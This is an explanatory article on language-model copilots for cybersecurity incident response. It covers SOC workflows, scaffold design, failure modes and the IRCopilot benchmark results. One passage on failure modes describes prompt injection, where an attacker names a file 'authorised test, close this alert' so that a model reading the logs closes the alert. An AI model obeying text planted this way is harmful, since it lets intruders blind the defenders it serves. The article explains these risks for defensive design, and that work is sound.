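# Language-model copilots for cybersecurity incident response: how they are built and where they fail on complex incidents

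## What incident response involves and how a language model is put to work on it

Cybersecurity incident response is the work of dealing with attacks on an organisation's computer systems. Responders decide which alarms are real, find out what the attacker did, stop the attack and restore the systems. Larger organisations usually assign this work to a security operations centre (SOC), a team that also monitors their systems for attacks. Since 2023, researchers and security companies have been building software that uses large language models for these tasks. Some of these systems are copilots, which advise or draft actions while a person remains responsible for them. Others are closer to agents, models that choose and call tools in a loop until they finish a task.

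*Incident Response Recommendations and Considerations for Cybersecurity Risk Management* (Nelson, Rekhi and colleagues, 2025) is the current edition, SP 800-61 Revision 3, of a widely used incident response guide from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). It defines an incident as an occurrence that, without lawful authority, endangers the confidentiality, integrity or availability of information or an information system, or that breaks the law or a security policy. An event is any observable occurrence on a computer, such as a login attempt or a software update. When NIST published the previous edition in 2012, incidents were fairly rare and responders usually finished with one in a day or two. Incidents are now frequent, and recovery often takes weeks or months.

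The guide sorts security work under six headings. Govern, Identify and Protect cover preparation, while Detect, Respond and Recover cover the incident itself. In practice, handling an incident involves four stages: triage, investigation, containment and recovery.

### The records and tools of a SOC

Most of what responders learn about an attack comes from logs. A log is a dated list of events that a machine or program records as it runs, such as who logged in, which program started and which address a connection went to. Nelson and colleagues advise organisations to copy logs constantly to a few central servers, which also keeps a copy out of reach of an intruder who wipes the original.

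Analysts search these records in a security information and event management (SIEM) system, which puts records from different machines into a common format and raises an alert when they match a rule. Endpoint detection and response (EDR) sensors run on individual laptops and servers. They record which programs start and what those programs do, and an analyst can use them to cut a machine off from the network.

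A SOC writes playbooks, which are fixed lists of steps, for familiar kinds of incident. People follow some of them, and others run automatically on a SOAR (security orchestration, automation and response) platform, which might, for instance, disable an account whenever a certain alert fires. An automatic playbook does the same thing every time, which makes it predictable but of little use in a case its writer did not foresee. Nelson and colleagues concede that nobody can write detailed procedures for every situation. A language model might help in the situations that playbooks don't cover.

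Responders describe what attackers do using MITRE ATT&CK, a public catalogue that the American non-profit MITRE maintains. It covers attackers' aims, called tactics, such as keeping access to a machine, and the ways of achieving them, called techniques, such as scheduling a program to restart by itself. The current version, 20, is from October 2026, and MITRE's *Updates* (2026) lists new techniques involving AI among the changes.

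Security operations centres (SOCs) are short of staff. *Large Language Models for Security Operations Centers* (Habibzadeh, Fevzi and Ebrahimi Atani, 2025) cites industry estimates of between 1.8 and 4 million unfilled security jobs worldwide. The survey also describes how SOCs usually divide the work. Tier 1 analysts, often juniors, sort incoming alerts, Tier 2 analysts investigate the serious ones, and Tier 3 analysts handle major incidents and hunt for intruders. A Tier 4 analyst manages the whole operation. Analysts can also suffer from alert fatigue, in which they receive so many alarms that they struggle to tell real threats from false positives (harmless activity treated as an attack).

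### One small intrusion, from alert to recovery

An invented case shows how the stages fit together. The company has a few hundred staff, and the day is a Tuesday.

- 09:12: A payroll clerk follows a link in an email and types her password into a copy of the company's login page.
- 09:47: Someone logs in to her account from a country where the company has no staff, and uses the remote-access service to reach her office PC.
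- 10:20: The intruder creates a scheduled task on the PC that starts a remote-control program at every reboot.
- 11:05: From the PC, the intruder logs in to a file server with an administrator's password found in an old script.
- 13:30: The file server sends six gigabytes of personnel records to an outside address.

Nobody in the SOC sees this list. At 09:48 a Tier 1 analyst receives an alert for a login from an unfamiliar place, one of several hundred alerts that day.

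**Triage** is deciding whether an alert reflects a real attack and how urgent it is. The analyst has little evidence: the alert, the clerk's login history and perhaps a phone call to ask whether she is travelling. An analyst who dismisses a real attack leaves the intruder free for the rest of the day, but treating every traveller as an intruder locks staff out of their accounts and takes up hours the SOC needs for other work. Nelson and colleagues advise against handling incidents in order of arrival, and call weighing an incident's overall risk and setting its priority perhaps the most critical decision points in the whole process.

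In the **investigation**, the analyst traces the attack back to the email and forward to the server. The mail log holds the message with the link. The remote-access log connects the foreign address to the clerk's PC, whose endpoint sensor recorded the scheduled task and the outgoing login. The server's own log shows the administrator's account in use at 11:05, and the firewall log shows the six gigabytes leaving. No single record contains the whole attack, and each search depends on a name, time or address found in an earlier one.

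The analyst has to decide when they know enough to act. Stopping at the PC would leave the intruder in control of the file server. Nelson and colleagues warn more generally that a superficial search for signs of compromise on other machines can let an incident continue there indefinitely. But an analyst who mistakes a routine backup job for the intruder's work may have a healthy server rebuilt unnecessarily.

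**Containment** means actions that stop an attack from spreading, such as isolating a machine or resetting an account. The actions needed change as the attack progresses. At 10:00, resetting the clerk's password and closing her open sessions would probably have ended the attack. By noon the same reset achieves little, because the intruder has an administrator's password and a program on the PC that restarts by itself. The SOC must now isolate the PC, disable the administrator's account and perhaps disconnect the file server, which would stop the payroll run. The NIST guide allows senior managers to reserve such major decisions for themselves, and it expects an organisation's policy to state in advance who may disconnect or shut down equipment. Responders sometimes delay containment to watch the attacker and gather evidence. Nelson and colleagues call this dangerous, since the attacker may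 take over other systems in the meantime.

**Recovery** follows a remediation plan, a list of steps to remove the attacker's traces, close the way in and restore normal service. In this case the plan would include rebuilding the PC, changing both passwords, removing the administrator's password from the script and checking the server's files against a backup from before Tuesday. The scheduled task is a persistence mechanism, a change an attacker leaves behind to keep access after a reboot or a partial clean-up. If the team changes the passwords but overlooks the task, the intruder regains access the next time the PC restarts. A team that wipes the PC before copying its records may never learn how the intruder got from there to the server. Under the NIST guide, responders also inspect backups for signs of compromise before using them, and verify each restored system before returning it to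 service.

### How a scaffold works

A base model, the language model used alone, takes in text and produces text. Given the 09:48 alert, it can explain what a login from an unfamiliar place usually means and list some sensible checks. It cannot look at the company's logs without a scaffold, the software around a model that splits the work into steps, supplies tools and memory, and checks outputs. Security journalists and vendors often call a scaffold a harness, as Johnson (2026) does in *UK cyber agency, threat companies tracking rise in AI-assisted hacks*.

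Most scaffolds are built around a loop. *LLM-Based Agents for Software and Systems Security* (Nie, Guo and colleagues, 2026), a review of 100 peer-reviewed papers on security agents, describes the loop as observing, reasoning and acting. In ReAct, a well-known version, the model alternates between written reasoning and tool calls. On the payroll case, ReAct might run as follows.

1. The scaffold sends the model the alert, together with a list of tools: a log search, a query to the endpoint sensors, a lookup for internet addresses.
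2. The model writes that it should first establish whether the clerk ever logs in from abroad, and requests a search of her logins over the past 90 days.
3. The scaffold, which at this point is ordinary code, runs the search and adds the result to the text: 212 logins, all from the office or her home town.
4. The model takes in the longer text and requests the next search, this time for everything else the foreign address connected to.

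The loop ends when the model returns an answer or reaches a step limit. The model has no direct access to the logs or machines. All its requests go through the scaffold, which can block them.

The main constraint on this loop is the context window, the maximum amount of text a model can take in at once. At every step, the window has to hold the model's instructions and everything it will use from the case so far. A busy server can log more text in a day than the window holds, so the scaffold has to cut, summarise or set aside most of what the tools return, and it can lose a crucial line by doing so.

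Many scaffolds reduce this problem by storing a task state outside the context window. The task state lists what the model has found, what it has ruled out and what it still has to do, and the scaffold copies the relevant parts back into the window at each step. In the payroll case, an entry such as "administrator account used on file server, 11:05" would remain in the task state after the original log lines had dropped out of the window.

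Retrieval supplies knowledge from outside the case. The scaffold searches a library of documents, such as the company's playbooks or recent reports on attackers, and pastes the closest matches into the prompt. Habibzadeh and colleagues present retrieval as a remedy for both invented facts and gaps in a model's specialist knowledge. In cybersecurity, such gaps appear quickly. According to MITRE's April *Updates* (2026), the ATT&CK catalogue split its "Defense Evasion" tactic into "Stealth" and "Defense Impairment" that month. A model that learned the catalogue earlier will keep using the old label unless something supplies the new one.

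Some designers also divide the work into roles. One model call plans the investigation, another writes the log queries and a third interprets the results. IRCopilot, for example, has four such roles. The roles often all use the same base model with different instructions. This division gives each call a narrower job and a shorter prompt, but it requires more calls and adds handovers where details can be lost.

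The last common part is a checking step. A second model call can compare a draft conclusion with the evidence, or ordinary code can check a specific fact, such as whether an address in the draft appears in the logs. Code is more reliable but can check only what someone has written as a rule. A model can judge a whole argument, but it may well repeat the original mistake if it also wrote the draft.

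### Four ways these systems fail

Hallucination is model output that is false or contradicts the evidence available to the model. A draft report on the payroll case might state that the intruder also accessed the company's mail server, though no log records a login. The sentence would look like the true ones around it, and a responder who believed it would spend an afternoon investigating the wrong machine.

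Context loss occurs when a model forgets or fails to use earlier findings during a long investigation. For example, the model might discover at its sixth step that the administrator's password was stolen, but by the thirtieth recommend resetting only the clerk's password. Xu, Zhuang and colleagues (2026), in *LLM agents security duality*, class weaknesses in maintaining context among an agent's internal flaws, which arise without an attacker's help.

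Investigations are especially exposed to both errors because each question depends on the answers to earlier ones, a process some papers call progressive questioning. An investigator might ask which account the intruder used, what address they connected from, which machine that address reached first, which machine came next, and where the data went. If the answer to the second question is the wrong address, the remaining searches will follow the wrong connections. If a model has a 90 per cent chance of answering each of the five questions correctly, given correct answers to the earlier ones, its chance of answering all five correctly is 0.9⁵, or about 59 per cent.

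In prompt injection, an attacker plants text in data to change what a model does when it reads that data. Xu and colleagues trace it to a failure to separate instructions from content, since both reach the model as text. Attackers have many openings in incident response because they choose some of the words that end up in logs, including file names and the usernames they try. The payroll intruder could name a file "authorised test, close this alert", which a human analyst would find suspicious but which might lead a model to close the alert.

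### How much authority to give the model

The organisation that installs such a system decides what the model may do with its conclusions. A model that only advises might report that the clerk's account looks compromised and suggest a reset, leaving the analyst to carry it out. A model that may act after approval prepares the command that isolates the PC, and the scaffold holds the command until a person accepts it. A model that acts alone isolates the PC and informs the analyst afterwards. Approval protects the organisation only if the approver can see the evidence and has time to review it.

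Security software could act unattended before language models were involved. Nelson and colleagues suggest that organisations consider letting it quarantine malware or move a compromised machine to an isolated network automatically, provided that staff can also choose actions by hand. Such software follows rules that someone wrote and could test beforehand, whereas a language model chooses its action during the incident. The controls on that choice are immature. Nie and colleagues conclude that the field has built agents that can act, but not yet agents with bounded authority or auditable behaviour.

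Dave Chismon, a chief technology officer at the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), argues that defenders cannot use AI as freely as attackers do (reported in Martin, 2026, *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders*). An attacker's tool gets a clear signal of success when an exploit works. Defenders often have no such signal, and they work on live systems, where a bad firewall rule can cause the disruption they were trying to prevent. Chismon concludes that a person has to weigh each action and answer for it.

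Under the NCSC's own framework, the risk of automating an action depends on its reach, impact, criticality, predictability and reversibility, so the answer may differ between actions. Resetting the clerk's password affects one person, who could be working again within minutes, and at 10:00 it would probably have ended the attack. Disconnecting the file server affects the whole company during payroll week. There is a reasonable case for letting a model reset the password on its own, but hardly any for letting it disconnect the server.

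Waiting for approval is also becoming riskier. On 24 November 2026 the NCSC reported "a marked rise" since September in AI-assisted attacks that combine software designed for authorised mock attacks with cheap open models. Johnson reports that the weaknesses being exploited are old, but attackers can now exploit them faster, more persistently and more cheaply. Eric Loui of the security company CrowdStrike described a case in which an attacker gave an agent only rudimentary instructions, and within 90 minutes it had found and exploited a flaw at a healthcare organisation in Argentina. Such attacks are noisy and so easy to detect for now, but the NCSC warns that future tools may be designed more for stealth (Martin, 2026, *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks*).

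## How unaided language models failed on 130 incident-response sub-tasks

The May 2025 paper on IRCopilot, a four-role scaffold, tested how base models handle incident response and used the failures it found to design the scaffold. Newer models have since replaced the ones tested, but the study is a good starting point because it scored each incident step by step and recorded a cause for every missed step.

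### Twelve practice machines

The test uses 12 practice computers set up to look as they would after a break-in. They come from the training platforms TryHackMe, XuanJi and ZGSF. Three security specialists, each with more than five years' experience, helped design the test. They rated three computers easy, six medium and three hard, based on their own attempts, discussion and completion rates.

The team then divided each incident into separately scored sub-tasks, such as finding the attacker's address. There are 130 in all, from 6 on the shortest machines to 22 on the longest. They fall into 27 types based on the NIST guide, of which 7 concern detection (checking for unauthorised accounts, for example), 15 response and 5 recovery. The specialists also worked through the machines independently, and the team adjusted the sub-tasks where an incident had more than one valid solution.

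A person ran the commands each model proposed and returned the output, but contributed no ideas. The procedure follows *PentestGPT* (2023), a study of language models in penetration testing, where testers attack a system with its owner's permission. In that study, the testers had to run commands even when they could see an error, and report the results without comment. *IRCopilot* gave all the models the same prompts and told them not to use external automated tools. A machine counted as solved only if the model completed every sub-task on it.

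The five models were GPT-4, GPT-4o and o1 from OpenAI, Claude 3.5 Sonnet from Anthropic, and DeepSeek-V3, an open model from the Chinese company DeepSeek. Only o1 was built to reason at length before answering.

| Model | Sub-tasks completed (of 130) | Share | Machines solved (of 12) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 76 | 58% | 1 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 85 | 65% | 1 |
| GPT-4o | 94 | 72% | 3 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 108 | 83% | 5 |
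| o1 | 113 | 87% | 5 |

### Why high scores left most incidents unsolved

o1 completed 87 per cent of the sub-tasks but solved only 5 of the 12 machines, or 42 per cent. Some gap of this kind is unavoidable when a single miss spoils the whole machine. The machines have 130 ÷ 12, or about 10.8, sub-tasks each. If o1 had an 87 per cent chance on every sub-task, regardless of how it did on the others, its chance of completing an average machine would be 0.87^10.8, or about 22 per cent.

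*The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (2025) treats the general case. Suppose a model gets each step right with probability p, independently of the other steps, and never corrects a mistake. The number of steps H that it can complete with probability s is then

H = ln s ÷ ln p.

A per-step success rate in the eighties is far too low for reliable incident response. At 87 per cent, a model has an even chance of finishing a task of about five steps. On a machine with 10.8 sub-tasks, it would need about 94 per cent per step for an even chance, and about 99 per cent to solve nine such machines in ten.

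Yet o1 solved nearly twice as many machines as the simple calculation predicts. Part of the difference arises because the machines vary in length, and short ones are much easier to complete than average ones. When the calculation uses each machine's actual length, it predicts that o1 would solve 3.1 machines, and o1 solved 5. With only 12 machines, that difference could easily be luck. But the other models also did better than they would be expected to if their errors were independent. Claude 3.5 Sonnet solved 5 machines when about 2 were expected, and GPT-4o solved 3 when fewer than 1 was expected.

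The likely reason is that failures cluster on certain machines. GPT-4o solved three machines without missing a sub-task. It missed 36 sub-tasks across the other nine, with at least two on each machine and seven on the worst.

Clustering could have two causes. An early mistake may lead the model to the wrong evidence and spoil the steps that follow, or a machine may require knowledge that the model lacks throughout. The scores do not separate these explanations, though later tests in which each answer depends on earlier ones examine the first more directly. *The Horizon Gap* (2026), a survey of agents on long tasks, describes independent errors as a useful baseline that experiments have not confirmed. It points instead to a split between runs that go well and runs that go badly wrong, with no reliable way to predict which will occur. For a SOC, a model's average accuracy is therefore a poor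 guide to how it will perform on a particular incident.

### What went wrong in 174 cases

The five models missed 174 sub-tasks between them. The IRCopilot team examined the failures by hand and assigned one cause to each.

| Cause | GPT-4 | DeepSeek-V3 | GPT-4o | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | o1 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong strategy | 20 | 20 | 14 | 12 | 8 | 74 |
| Wrong commands | 11 | 6 | 10 | 2 | 1 | 30 |
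| Ignored information | 7 | 7 | 5 | 1 | 4 | 24 |
| Wrong guidance | 8 | 4 | 2 | 2 | 4 | 20 |
| Misread results | 5 | 5 | 2 | 2 | 0 | 14 |
| Lost context | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 | 0 | 12 |
| All causes | 54 | 45 | 36 | 22 | 17 | 174 |

A wrong strategy is a poor choice of what to investigate or in what order. Wrong commands include those that contain errors and those that do not suit the operating system. Wrong guidance is bad advice about where to look. On one Windows machine, for instance, the responder had to find when the intruder read a stored cryptographic key. The models recommended searching the log for events 4656 and 4663, which cover file access in general, rather than event 5058, which records operations on key files.

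o1 made far fewer mechanical errors than GPT-4. Wrong commands fell from 11 to 1, and misread results from 5 to 0. Wrong strategies, in which the model looked for the wrong thing, fell by a smaller proportion, from 20 to 8, so their share of all failures rose from 37 to 47 per cent.

### Searching for the word "flag"

The team's example of a wrong strategy comes from Linux 1, one of the easy machines. In the scenario, according to the online walkthrough *linux-web1*, a colleague's development server has been hacked, and the responder must find the attacker's address and three flags. A flag is a short piece of text hidden in an exercise; finding it proves that the responder has looked in the right place.

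The failed plan was to search for the word "flag", starting with files on the disk whose names began with it, then moving on to memory, network traffic, scripts and system settings. The flags were inside files with ordinary names, so a search by file name could not find them.

A solution published as *应急响应靶机练习-Linux1* (2025) reaches all three by following the intruder's tracks:

1. The login records show one remote address failing repeatedly to log in as the administrator at 19:29. At 20:23 the same address gets in with a cryptographic key instead of a password.
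2. The administrator's command history contains the first flag. It also shows that someone edited a script that runs whenever the server starts.
3. The startup script contains the second flag.
4. The administrator's list of accepted keys has an entry with traces of Redis, a database program, and the Redis log shows connections from the same remote address.
5. The Redis settings file contains the third flag. It also allows connections from anywhere without a password.

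By the end, the responder has the flags and an explanation of the attack. The intruder used the open database to plant a key, which provides persistence because it still works after the administrator changes the password. A remediation plan has to remove the key and close the database. Real intruders do not label their traces, and even a successful keyword search would not have shown that either step was needed.

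The example also shows how hard it is to assign a single cause to a failure. Searching the contents of every file, instead of the file names, would probably have found all three flags, so another reader could reasonably have classed the failure as a wrong command.

### An account list with an account missing

The example of a wrong command comes from a hard Windows machine called Where-1S-tHe-Hacker, where one sub-task is to find hidden accounts that the intruder created. The model proposed running `net user`, the standard Windows command for listing accounts, then looking more closely at any suspicious names. This is usually sensible advice, but `net user` does not list every account.

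Attackers can hide an account from `net user` by adding a dollar sign to the end of the account's name. *RID Hijacking Technique Utilized by Andariel Attack Group*, from the security company AhnLab, describes real break-ins in which the Andariel group did this and also changed the account's internal number so that Windows treated it as an administrator. When AhnLab compared several ways of listing accounts, `net user` missed the hidden one, but the WMIC administration tool and the part of the Windows registry that stores account details both revealed it. The IRCopilot team gives the same two methods as the correct answer for the practice machine.

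This kind of error is easy to overlook because the command runs normally and returns a believable list, with no sign that a name is missing. In a real incident, a responder who trusted the list would leave the intruder with a working login after the clean-up. Ordinary software can help. Elastic's detection rule *Creation of a Hidden Local User Account* monitors the registry for new account names ending in a dollar sign, so it does not depend on anyone choosing the right command afterwards.

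### How much a better memory would have helped

Designers of security agents often treat memory as the main problem, partly because of *PentestGPT*. The paper tested GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and Google's Bard on 13 machines and found that lost context was the most common cause of failure, with 74 cases against 55 for false commands. It attributed the lost context to small context windows, since GPT-4's held only about 8,000 tokens, or word fragments.

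Lost context was the least common cause of failure in the IRCopilot test, accounting for 12 of the 174 failures (7 per cent), none of them by o1. Larger context windows probably explain some of the difference from the penetration-testing study, since GPT-4o's holds up to 128,000 tokens. The two studies also used different tasks and counted failures differently. The penetration-testing researchers could list several causes for one trial, whereas the IRCopilot team chose one per missed sub-task.

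Counting the 24 cases in which the model ignored information it already had as memory failures would bring the total to 36, still less than half the number of wrong strategies. The true figure could be higher, because a model that has forgotten a finding may then write a bad plan, and a reader of the session might record only the bad plan.

Lovelace, Berryman and colleagues (2026), in *Big Enough to Break Out*, tested the effect of memory directly, though for attacking machines, not investigating them. They gave two penetration-testing systems a record of what the agent had already explored. The older system used the open model Kimi K2.5 and needed a person to run its commands, while the newer one used Claude Opus 4.8 and ran by itself. Neither solved more machines with the extra memory. The older system's average reasoning time per cycle rose from 99 to 287 seconds on the one machine where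 they tried it.

That result is weaker evidence against memory than it first appears. The newer system solved every machine with or without the added memory and never repeated an exploration task it had lost track of, so it had no such failures for the memory to prevent. The three failed runs that Lovelace and colleagues reviewed are more informative. All came from the older system without the added memory, and in each the agent did not act on relevant findings it already had. In one run, it found a file whose name was the password it needed, but it tried the file's contents instead and then spent about ten cycles guessing passwords. In another, the agent did forget earlier work and repeat it, but the run finally stalled because the agent misread a web path as a memory address.

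Deng, Liu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *What Makes a Good LLM Agent for Real-world Penetration Testing?*, reach a similar diagnosis from a review of 28 systems. They find that better tools and prompts fix some failures, but failures of planning and of keeping track of the task persist across models. They attribute the persistent failures to agents' inability to judge how difficult a task is while working on it. An agent without that judgement may keep guessing passwords long after a person would have tried something else. Their account leaves some role for memory, because keeping track of a task depends partly on it.

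Memory is therefore worth having, but a scaffold that improved nothing else would have left most of the 174 failures in place.

### How far the results can be trusted

The difficulty ratings are a poor guide to the models' performance. o1 completed 86 per cent of the sub-tasks on easy machines, 87 per cent on medium ones and 88 per cent on hard ones. It solved one of the three easy machines and one of the three hard ones, so one more success in either group would raise that group's success rate by 33 percentage points. The IRCopilot paper attributes the small number of hard cases to a shortage of public ones.

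The exercises also leave out much of a SOC's work. Every machine had been attacked, so no model had to decide whether an alert was real, and the models were often told what to find. In the payroll case, nobody would have told the analyst there was a scheduled task to find. A model that struggles with strategy when given a list of objectives would probably do worse without one.

Some models may have seen the answers during training, since solutions to practice machines circulate online. The team compared each machine's release date with each model's knowledge cutoff, the date its training data ends. In 33 of the 60 pairs of model and machine, the machine was released after the cutoff. Ten of the 12 machines were new to GPT-4, GPT-4o and o1, but only three were new to Claude 3.5 Sonnet and none to DeepSeek-V3. At least three of o1's five successes must therefore have been on machines released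 after its cutoff. Claude 3.5 Sonnet's five successes are harder to interpret because it could have seen solutions to nine of the machines. DeepSeek-V3 could have seen solutions to all 12 machines but solved only one, so exposure alone was not enough.

The team also asked the models about the cases and read their reasoning for signs of prior knowledge. These checks are weaker evidence than the dates, because a model may use something it has memorised without being able to describe it.

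These scores are now out of date. In tests by Lovelace and colleagues, Claude Opus 4.8 completed all 14 sub-tasks in every valid run on two practice machines, although public solutions exist for those too. Planning remained a problem on a third machine, which required a much longer chain of steps. There, the newer Claude Opus 5 used all 60 of its allowed decisions in each of three runs without gaining a foothold. It kept splitting its work on the same two services into further checks, rather than repeating work it had forgotten, and in two of the runs the final record contains no attempt to break in.

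## IRCopilot: four cooperating roles and a shared task tree

Wrong strategies were the most common cause of the base models' failures, so a scaffold for incident response needs to improve how the model plans. *IRCopilot* (Lin, Liu and colleagues, 2025) tries to do this by copying human response teams, in which a leader makes a plan, gives each member a task, and revises the plan when the results come back. It divides this work among four roles, called the Planner, Generator, Analyst and Reflector. All four use the same base model with different instructions, and they share a written record of the investigation called the incident response tree.

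### What each role does

The Planner, the lead role, takes in the responder's questions and some basic facts about the machine. It writes the task tree, chooses the next task and sends it to the Generator with a short description.

The Generator turns that task into commands. Its instructions limit it to the current task so that other lines of evidence do not distract it. It first breaks the task into steps, then writes commands suited to the operating system named in the tree. When there are several methods, it must offer as many as it can. This rule fixed the hidden-account failure, in which the base models relied on `net user`. The Generator suggested the registry and WMIC instead.

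A person runs the commands and returns the output to the Analyst, which looks for anything that needs following up and adds it to the task tree. The Analyst uses tree-of-thoughts prompting, in which a model writes out several lines of reasoning, compares them, and can return to an earlier step if one fails.

The Reflector checks the task tree, the Planner's decisions, the Generator's commands and the results for missed information, mistaken steps and claims that contradict the evidence. Its prompts include examples of good answers and of answers to avoid.

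| Role | Takes in | Passes on | Failures it targets |
|---|---|---|---|
| Planner | Objectives, the Analyst's findings | The tree and the next task | Wrong strategy, lost context |
| Generator | One task | Steps and commands | Wrong commands, wrong guidance |
| Analyst | Command output | New tasks and findings | Wrong strategy, ignored information |
| Reflector | Tree, decisions, commands, output | Corrections | Hallucination, exposure of private data |

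Each role has its own session with a separate conversation history, so a long log that the Analyst reads doesn't fill the Planner's context window. But if the Analyst leaves out a detail, the Planner may never receive it unless the Reflector detects the omission.

### The incident response tree

*IRCopilot* adapts its tree from the task tree in *PentestGPT*, and the two papers share two authors. A penetration-testing task tree is a pair (N, A), where N is a set of entries arranged as a tree and A assigns each entry a set of labelled values, such as a status. The model reads and writes both as a numbered list.

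IRCopilot's task tree contains objectives, which are things the responder has to find out or do, and procedures, which are steps that might help. When the objectives are specific and the method is clear, the Planner lists only objectives. Otherwise it adds procedures, in an order of priority suggested by the security specialists who helped build the benchmark.

The payroll case shows how the tree might develop. Suppose the SOC uses IRCopilot to investigate the clerk's PC, and the Planner starts with this:

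```
1. Incident response objectives (Windows)
   1.1 Intruder's address - To-do
   1.2 Persistence mechanism - To-do
   1.3 Next machine reached - To-do
2. Incident response procedures
   2.1 Review the remote-access log - To-do
   2.2 Review scheduled tasks - To-do
   2.3 Review outgoing connections - To-do
```

1. The Planner chooses task 2.1, the Generator writes a command to search the remote-access log, and the responder runs it.
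2. The output shows a login at 09:47 from 203.0.113.7. The address replaces "To-do" beside objective 1.1, and the login goes under task 2.1 as a result.
3. The Planner moves on to task 2.2. The output includes a scheduled task created at 10:20, which starts a remote-control program.
4. The Analyst decides that this program needs a closer look and adds a new branch, 2.2.1.

The tree now looks like this:

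```
1. Incident response objectives (Windows)
   1.1 Intruder's address (203.0.113.7)
   1.2 Persistence mechanism (scheduled task, 10:20)
   1.3 Next machine reached - To-do
2. Incident response procedures
   2.1 Review the remote-access log - Completed
       Result: login at 09:47 from 203.0.113.7
   2.2 Review scheduled tasks - Completed
       Result: task starts a remote-control program
       2.2.1 Examine the remote-control program - To-do
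   2.3 Review outgoing connections - To-do
```

Suppose the Planner's next draft changes objective 1.3 from "Next machine reached" to "Mail server compromised", a claim that no record supports. The Reflector does not allow changes to the objectives, so it rejects the draft. The scaffold restores the previous tree, and the Planner tries again.

Procedures can also have the status "N/A" if they do not apply. The Planner's instructions forbid this label for objectives, so the model cannot drop a question because it is hard. The instructions also require the Planner to keep unverified information out of the tree and to add branches only where a task is unclear or needs more investigation.

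These rules protect the tree's structure better than its contents. If step 2 had recorded the wrong address, every later task would have started from that mistake. The Reflector might catch it by comparing the entry with the log, but it runs on the same base model and could misread the log in the same way. *PentestGPT* has a similar limitation. After each result, it checks that only the lowest-level entries have changed, and sends the tree back for correction if anything else has.

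The Planner also prioritizes recently added tasks. *PentestGPT* describes favoring the latest task as a weakness of base models, which tend to focus on one service and neglect the rest. In IRCopilot, the neglected tasks at least remain on the list. On a practice machine called Nacos, for example, the Planner worked through database files in one directory while the command history, listed earlier, was still unexamined.

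The tree also doesn't record how hard a task is likely to be, or when to give up on it. Deng and colleagues added an estimate of difficulty to a later version of PentestGPT, which broke into four of the five machines on a practice company network, compared with two for earlier systems. Nobody appears to have tried the same change in IRCopilot.

### Results on the 130 sub-tasks

*IRCopilot* reports its main results as percentages, from 114 to 150, of the number of sub-tasks each model completed without the scaffold. A result of 150 per cent means the model completed 1.5 times as many sub-tasks with the scaffold as it did alone. The table converts these percentages to the number of sub-tasks completed out of 130.

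| Base model | Alone | In IRCopilot | Gain | Share of misses removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 76 | 114 | 38 | 70% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 85 | 117 | 32 | 71% |
| GPT-4o | 94 | 128 | 34 | 94% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 108 | 128 or 129 | 20 or 21 | 91% or 95% |
| o1 | 113 | 129 | 16 | 94% |

The percentage gains are largest for weak models, partly because strong models had less room to improve. But IRCopilot removed almost all of the misses by GPT-4o and o1, while GPT-4 still had 16 of its original 54 misses. A model probably has to be fairly capable already to keep the tree accurate and judge its own output.

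Adding the IRCopilot scaffold helped as much as using a better model. GPT-4 in IRCopilot completed 114 sub-tasks, one more than o1 alone, and GPT-4o in IRCopilot completed 15 more than o1 alone. The scaffold had a larger effect on the number of machines completed in full, which rose from 3 to 10 of the 12 for GPT-4o and from 5 to 11 for o1.

Three versions came within two sub-tasks of a perfect score, so the benchmark is too easy to separate them. But they differed greatly in price and speed. Lin and colleagues ran each machine ten times to measure how long the models took to answer.

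| Version | Sub-tasks completed | Average time per machine | Average cost per machine |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o alone | 94 | 99 seconds | not reported |
| IRCopilot with GPT-4o | 128 | 177 seconds | $0.44 |
| IRCopilot with o1 | 129 | 779 seconds | $3.63 |

Using o1 instead of GPT-4o gained one extra sub-task but cost about eight times as much and took more than four times as long. That sub-task cost about $38 over all 12 machines. Claude 3.5 Sonnet cost roughly five times as much as GPT-4o. Lin and colleagues therefore chose GPT-4o for their remaining experiments.

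A 78-second delay would hardly matter in most incidents. However, these times leave out network delays and the work of the person running the commands, so they do not show how long an investigation would take.

### Removing one role at a time

Lin and colleagues tested what each role contributed by removing the roles one at a time from the GPT-4o version and rerunning the benchmark.

| Version | Sub-tasks completed | Share of the full version's 128 |
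|---|---|---|
| Full IRCopilot | 128 | 100% |
| Without the Reflector | probably 110 | 86% |
| GPT-4o alone | 94 | 73% |
| Without the Generator | 90 | 70% |
| Without the Analyst | 62 | 48% |
| Without the Planner | 55 | 43% |

The percentages here are shares of 128, the number of sub-tasks the full version completed, and not of the 130 in the benchmark.

*IRCopilot* lists both 85.94 per cent and 90/128 in its entry for the Reflector, but 90 out of 128 sub-tasks is 70.31 per cent, the result without the Generator. The "90" is probably a copying error, since 85.94 per cent is 110 sub-tasks and fits the accompanying text, according to which this version did slightly better than GPT-4o alone. No corrected edition seems to have appeared. Sleeba C and Nath (2026), in *Bridging the First-Hour Gap*, a September survey of tools for police officers at the scene of a cybercrime, still cite the preprint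 from May 2025.

The four roles depend on one another, so removing one can damage the rest. Without the Planner, for instance, tasks go straight to roles whose instructions assume there is a tree. The loss from removing a role can therefore overstate what that role contributes by itself. Removing the Planner loses 73 sub-tasks and removing the Analyst loses 66, and the losses from all four removals add up to 195, although the whole scaffold gained only 34.

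This also explains how a scaffold with three of its four roles can do much worse than no scaffold. *PentestGPT* reports the same effect. Without its planning module, the system completed only 53.6 per cent as many sub-tasks as the full version, and fewer than GPT-4 alone. The paper attributes this to the remaining modules, which kept adding sub-tasks and long instructions that buried the original context.

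The results therefore show that IRCopilot needs its Planner and Analyst, but not whether a simpler design would do as well. Lin and colleagues did not test an obvious comparison, GPT-4o in a single session with instructions to keep the same tree. If that version also reached 128, the gain would be due to the tree, and the separate roles would be unnecessary.

### Thirty-five practice machines and five real ones

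In another trial, Lin and colleagues ran the GPT-4o version five times on each of 35 practice machines from the same three platforms. They counted a machine as solved if at least one attempt completed everything.

| Difficulty | Machines | Solved at least once | Successful attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 11 | 11 | 50 of 55 |
| Medium | 18 | 14 | 55 of 90 |
| Hard | 6 | 3 | 13 of 30 |
| All | 35 | 28 | 118 of 175 |

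These figures come from the results listed for each machine. For the XuanJi platform, those results add up to 4 of 6 medium machines and 3 of 4 hard ones, but the paper's summary gives 3 and 2.

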